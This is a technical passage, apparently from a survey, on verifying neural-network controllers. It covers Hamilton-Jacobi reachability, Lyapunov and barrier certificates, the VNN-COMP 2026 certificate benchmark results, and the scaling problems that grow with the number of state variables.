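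This also avoids two of the errors described earlier. Each range of commands belongs to one grid point, so mismatches between states and commands cannot exceed what the sensing error allows. Wrapping does not occur, because the grid can represent a set of any shape. Loose bounds on the network still matter because they give the imagined adversary extra commands to choose from at every moment. In a test with a rover avoiding obstacles, the set of states from which failure was possible was larger for a network than for the controller it had learned to imitate. Lin and colleagues attribute this partly to imperfect imitation and partly to loose bounds.

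They also compared the method with NNV on a rover whose controller has two hidden layers of 128 neurons. Both tools computed the set of states that could lead to a collision, and a smaller set means a tighter result:

| Horizon | Hamilton-Jacobi | NNV | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 s | 27.4 | 50.9 | 1.9 |
| 1.5 s | 58.1 | 162.2 | 2.8 |
| 2.5 s | 115.3 | 365.3 | 3.2 |

The ratio grows with the horizon. Lin and colleagues attribute this to wrapping, because NNV stored a box after each step in this test. A tool that stores a tighter-fitting shape might have done better. NNV took about 15 minutes on 24 processor cores, while the Hamilton-Jacobi method took about 17 seconds to bound the network and 10 to solve the equation on one GPU. However, the Hamilton-Jacobi solver approximates V by finite differences on a grid, which introduces numerical error that the network bounds don't cover. Its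 result is therefore not a strict proof like one from a validated Taylor model.

A larger network makes each bound slower to compute, but the number of bounds depends only on the grid. In the main rover experiment, the grid had 100 points for each of the three state variables and for time, or 100 million in total. Nearly all of the computation time went to the network bounds, which took about 30 minutes, or about 55,000 grid points per second. Solving the equation took 20 seconds.

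Adding state variables increases the computation much more. The attitude control benchmark has six, so a grid with 100 points per variable would have a trillion points, and computing the network bounds would take about seven months at the same rate. The quadrotor has 12, so even ten points per variable would make a grid that large. By contrast, the linear Taylor models of Shen and Chou store a matrix whose size grows with the square of the number of state variables, and Shen and Chou report experiments with up to 72 state variables. To handle more state variables with their own method, Lin and colleagues propose using tools that learn V instead of computing it on a grid.

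## Does proving a one-step certificate avoid the difficulty?

A certificate replaces the horizon with a condition on a single control step. Someone proposes a Lyapunov function V, which assigns a number to every state and is different from the V in Hamilton-Jacobi verification. The tool then checks that one step of the loop always lowers that number. It never passes a reachable set from one step to the next, so errors can't compound. If repeated steps were the only obstacle to closed-loop verification, certificates should scale about as well as image queries.

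### How one step covers all the later ones

Write g(x) for the state one control step after x, with the controller's command already included, and x* for the equilibrium, the state where the system should settle. V must be continuous, zero at x* and positive everywhere else. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* puts the remaining conditions in a form that an open-loop verifier can check. The user picks a box B around x*, a level ρ and a rate κ between 0 and 1. The verifier then has to prove that every x in B satisfies at least one of these:

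- V(x) ≥ ρ
- V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x), and g(x) lies in B.

Let S be the set of states in B with V(x) < ρ, and start the system anywhere in S. The first alternative is false there, so the second must hold. The next state therefore lies in B, and its V is lower than before and so still below ρ. That puts the next state in S as well, and the same argument applies to the step after it, and to every later one. After k steps

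V(xₖ) ≤ (1 − κ)ᵏ V(x₀),

which tends to zero, so the state tends to x*. The proof covers an unlimited number of steps, although the verifier examined only one.

The requirement that g(x) lies in B is easy to overlook. Take a one-dimensional loop with equilibrium 0, in which the next state is

- −1.5x if x is positive
- 0.5x if x is between −1 and 0
- 3x + 2.5 if x is below −1.

Let B be the interval from −1 to 1, and let V(x) be 4x for positive x and −x for negative x. A positive x moves to −1.5x, so V drops from 4x to 1.5x. A negative x in B moves halfway to zero, so V halves. V therefore falls by at least half from every nonzero state in B. But a system that starts at 1 goes to −1.5, −2, −3.5 and −8, and never comes back. The first step lowered V from 4 to 1.5 but moved the state outside B, where the decrease in V was not checked.

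Setting ρ = 2.6 fixes the problem. S then contains the states from −1 to 0.65, and none of them can jump further than −0.975, which is still in B. Starting from 0.6, the state goes to −0.9, −0.45 and −0.225, while V falls from 2.4 to 0.9, 0.45 and 0.225.

Since V falls at a known rate, a certificate can also prove that the system meets a deadline. CartPole's position and angle must shrink a hundredfold in 400 steps. If V were proportional to the squared distance from the target, it would have to fall by a factor of 10,000, which κ = 0.023 is enough to ensure. One check with that κ could replace verifying all 400 steps, provided that such a V exists and g describes the control step accurately.

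Disturbances also become simpler. After 50 steps, a symbolic bound on the unicycle depends on 50 separate speed disturbances, but a one-step condition contains only one. The tutorial allows V to rise a little because of the disturbance w:

V(next state) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x) + ψ(w)

where ψ(w) measures the size of the disturbance and never exceeds a limit ν. From a state with V at most ρ, the next value is at most (1 − κ)ρ + ν. This is no more than ρ as long as ν ≤ κρ, so the system can't leave the region however long the disturbance lasts.

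### Barrier functions

A barrier function h proves safety without proving that the system settles. It is positive or zero on a set of states that the designer considers safe and negative outside it. For a plant that moves continuously, there must be some α > 0 such that h′ ≥ −αh at every state where h is positive or zero. So h can fall no faster than an exponential decay, which approaches zero without crossing it, and a system that starts in the set stays there.

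The obvious choice of h often fails. In the cruise control benchmark, the gap must stay above 10 + 1.4v, so one could try

h = gap − 10 − 1.4v.

Suppose the rear car drives at 30, the lead car at 25 and the gap is 52, with the rear car neither speeding up nor braking. Then h is zero, but the gap is closing at 5 per second, so h is about to become negative. The controller can't prevent this, because the car's acceleration lags behind the command. A valid h has to exclude such states, for example by requiring a larger gap when the rear car is closing in. The designer, or a training procedure, has to find such a function.

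### The certificate benchmarks

The certificate problems in VNN-COMP 2026 are tiny by the standards of image classifiers. The table compares two of them and a new cruise-control benchmark with VGGNet16. Each result gives the number of proofs, then the number of counterexamples.

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | α,β-CROWN | Vibecheck | PyRAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSNC-ReLU | 275 | 6 | 80 | 68 + 12 | 68 + 12 | 0 + 8 |
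| cersyve | 1,000 to 4,000 | 2 to 6 | 12 | 6 + 6 | 6 + 6 | 5 + 6 |
| Nonlinear cruise control | not given | not given | 50 | 34 + 16 | 32 + 17 | 32 + 17 |
| VGGNet16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 18 + 0 | 16 + 0 | 15 + 0 |

The LSNC-ReLU benchmark uses a controller for a quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane. It follows 2024 work by Yang, Dai and colleagues on plants with general nonlinear equations. The benchmark replaces the quadrotor's equations with a small ReLU network trained to imitate them, so the queries contain no sines or cosines, and a proof applies to the network rather than the original equations. In each query, the verifier checks whether the Lyapunov condition holds on a random ring of states, where the Lyapunov function V lies between c₁ and c₂.

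Only α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck proved any of these properties. PyRAT proved most of the VGGNet16 properties but none for LSNC-ReLU, whose network has 500,000 times fewer parameters. The time limits explain some of this, since they averaged 20 minutes per query for VGGNet16 and under half a minute for LSNC-ReLU. But PyRAT decided all 186 ACAS Xu queries with a limit of about two minutes each, and those networks have five inputs and nearly 50 times as many parameters as the LSNC-ReLU network. So neither the parameter count nor the number of inputs accounts for the difficulty.

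Each cersyve query checks that every state the certificate classifies as safe satisfies the safety constraints and leads to a next state that is also classified as safe. The benchmark includes a pre-trained and a fine-tuned certificate for each control task, which may be why half of the properties are false. NeuralSAT also decided all 12 queries, and CORA decided 11.

The new cruise control benchmark is harder to interpret. Ladner and colleagues had not received a description of it, so it isn't clear whether its properties concern a single step. It has one network and 50 properties, written only in the new version of the competition's query format, which can express nonlinear constraints. α,β-CROWN decided all 50 queries but found 16 counterexamples, while Vibecheck and PyRAT each found 17. α,β-CROWN must therefore have proved at least one property that Vibecheck refuted, yet neither tool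 lost points.

The scoring rules allow this only when a counterexample needs the tolerance of 0.0001 on the network's output to qualify as a violation. Such a counterexample earns points but doesn't count as evidence against another tool's proof. The disputed property therefore probably holds or fails by an amount small enough for rounding errors to matter.

Two tools solved LSNC-ReLU completely, and three solved cersyve, so these benchmarks don't show where certificates stop being practical. But even with the horizon removed, certificate problems are still far smaller than image problems. The largest have six state variables, half as many as the quadrotor in ARCH-COMP.

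### A whole region instead of a small ball

Most neurons are stable in the small box of an image query, but a certificate has to hold throughout the region where the controller operates. The ReLUs of the controller and of V switch somewhere in that region, so the verifier has to divide it into smaller boxes.

The shape of the region also makes verification harder. Verifiers such as α,β-CROWN accept only boxes as input, but S is usually round, so the verifier has to show that V(x) ≥ ρ in the corners of the box B that lie outside S. Checking that V decreases throughout B would be simpler, but according to the tutorial, this is likely to fail even when a valid certificate exists.

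The corners matter more as the number of state variables grows. If S is a ball that just fits inside the box, it fills 79% of the box with two state variables, 8% with six and 0.03% with twelve. A verifier that bounds V well can dismiss large parts of the corners quickly, but it still has to locate the boundary of S.

A certificate that relates several trajectories needs even more inputs. One example in the tutorial is contraction, the property that any two nearby trajectories move closer together. The contraction condition involves a state and a small displacement from it, so a plant with six state variables gives a query with twelve inputs.

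### A margin that shrinks to nothing

A Lyapunov condition has no margin at the equilibrium, whereas an image query can have a comfortable margin everywhere in its box. A system at the equilibrium stays there, so V stays at zero, and nearby V falls only slightly.

The loop g(x) = x/2 halves x at every step. With V(x) = x², the decrease V(x) − V(g(x)) is x² − x²/4 = 0.75x², which is positive everywhere except at zero. If a tool bounds the two terms separately on an interval from l to u, with l positive, the bounds are V(x) ≥ l² and V(g(x)) ≤ u²/4, so the tool can prove a decrease only if u is less than 2l. Linear bounds keep track of x in both terms, so they succeed for u up to almost 14l. Neither method works on an interval that contains zero, and the intervals have to become narrower as they approach it.

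With more state variables, this multiplies the number of boxes. Suppose that the tool can handle a box only if it is no wider than its distance from the equilibrium. Then a shell that reaches from distance 0.5 to distance 1 along each axis takes 4ⁿ − 2ⁿ boxes for n state variables:

| State variables | Boxes per shell | Boxes for ten shells |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 12 | 120 |
| 4 | 240 | 2,400 |
| 6 | 4,032 | 40,320 |
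| 12 | 16.8 million | 168 million |

Each shell is half as wide as the one outside it and takes the same number of boxes. Ten shells reach to within 0.001 of the equilibrium. According to the tutorial, a GPU can process tens of thousands of boxes at once. Six state variables are therefore manageable under this assumption, while twelve would take thousands of batches. If the bounds are looser and each box can be only half as wide, the number of boxes grows 64-fold for six state variables and 4,096-fold for twelve. A tool can reduce the number of boxes somewhat by splitting unevenly. For example, α,β-CROWN can split the variable that contributes most to the variation of its linear bound, so it doesn't have to halve every range equally often.

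No finite number of shells reaches the equilibrium itself, so tools weaken the condition slightly. One example in the tutorial uses κ = 0.1 and accepts any state where

V(g(x)) ≤ 0.9V(x) + 0.000001.

As long as the state stays in the region, V then settles at or below 0.00001, because at that value the 10% decrease equals the tolerance. The proof therefore shows that the system ends up very close to the equilibrium, but not that it converges to it. For continuous motion, the tutorial leaves out the states with V below a small value c₁ and proves that every trajectory from the larger region enters this inner set and stays there. The rings in LSNC-ReLU similarly leave out the centre.

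### Controller, plant and V in one expression

The expression V(g(x)) − (1 − κ)V(x) includes V at both the current state x and the next state g(x), which depends on x through the controller and the plant. The two values largely cancel, so even within a single step the verifier has to track how both depend on x, which is the same problem that arises in reachability analysis.

For a plant that moves continuously, V has to fall at the rate

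∇V(x) · f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x)

where π is the controller and ∇V the slope of V. The left side multiplies the slope of one network by equations that contain another. Near the equilibrium, both factors are roughly proportional to the distance r from it, so the margin is roughly proportional to r². As with the products in attention layers, the error of a linear bound is limited by the product of the two factors' ranges, which is roughly proportional to w² over a box of width w. The bound therefore succeeds only if w is small compared with r, which is the assumption behind the table of shells.

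α,β-CROWN handles the slope by adding operations to the computation graph that calculate ∇V with the chain rule, and then bounding the larger graph as usual. The user also has to prove that trajectories can't leave through the sides of the box. On every part of a side where V is at most ρ, the motion must not point outwards. The condition assumes a controller that reacts continuously, as immrax does.

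Another approach uses curvature. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* (2026) calls verification the main challenge in training neural Lyapunov functions. It says that interval methods often give useless bounds on large regions. Its own scheme limits the size of the second derivatives and combines this limit with a Taylor expansion. If F is the quantity that must be positive, c the centre of a ball with radius r and H the limit, then everywhere in the ball

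F(x) ≥ F(c) − |∇F(c)|r − Hr²/2.

The last term shrinks with the square of r, so splitting a region into smaller pieces tightens the bound quickly.

### Finding V

A reachability tool needs only the plant, the controller and the initial set, whereas a certificate check also needs V. If the check fails, the cause may be an unstable controller, the wrong V, or bounds that are too loose.

Most neural approaches train the controller and V together. The usual method, counterexample-guided synthesis, searches for states that break the condition, adds them to the training data and trains again. The resulting networks can satisfy the condition and still be hard to verify, because the training does not favour weights that make them easy to bound.

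CT-BaB, the method behind the networks in LSNC-ReLU, uses certified training instead. It divides the region into boxes and computes a lower bound on the margin in each. The loss is zero for a box with a positive bound and grows as the bound becomes more negative. If training can't make the bound positive in some box, CT-BaB splits that box and continues training on the pieces. The tutorial reports that a planar quadrotor's controller was five times faster to verify after certified training of this kind than after counterexample-guided training.

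In certified training for image classifiers, the boxes surround individual images and do not cover the space between them. CT-BaB's boxes have to fill the region, so their number can grow with the state dimension during both training and verification.

Clip-and-Verify speeds up the check itself. The control problems on which it saved more than half of the running time were neural Lyapunov functions, according to its developers' account in the report by Kaulen and colleagues. To remove parts of the input set, it uses linear bounds that a verifier would otherwise discard. Suppose that on the square where x₁ and x₂ run from 0 to 1, the verifier has found that

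F(x) ≥ 2x₁ + x₂ − 0.6.

F can fail to be positive only where 2x₁ + x₂ ≤ 0.6, so x₁ is at most 0.3 and x₂ at most 0.6. The remaining box has 18% of the original area. Halving the range of x₁ instead would prove the right half and leave 50%. Saving half the work is useful, but with six state variables, making every box 12% narrower outweighs that saving because it doubles the number of boxes.

The gains over older methods are much larger for continuous-time systems. Earlier work relied on dReal, a general solver for formulas over real numbers. *Two-Stage Learning of Stabilizing Neural Controllers via Zubov Sampling* (2025) extended α,β-CROWN to these systems and reports checks 40 to 10,000 times faster than dReal's. Its training method estimates the boundary of the region of attraction (the states from which the system converges) and expands the training region as it goes. The certified regions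 had 5 to 150,000 times the volume of those from earlier methods. Volume exaggerates such gains when there are many state variables, since a six-dimensional region about 7 times as wide has 150,000 times the volume.

General solvers are still used for small systems. *Learning neural controllers for nonlinear systems from data* (2026) trained a controller that holds an iron ball at a chosen height, a system with three state variables, and used dReal to confirm the controller's certificate. In a numerical calculation, V fell over a larger set of states than the certified region, so the controller probably works from more starting states than the proof covers.
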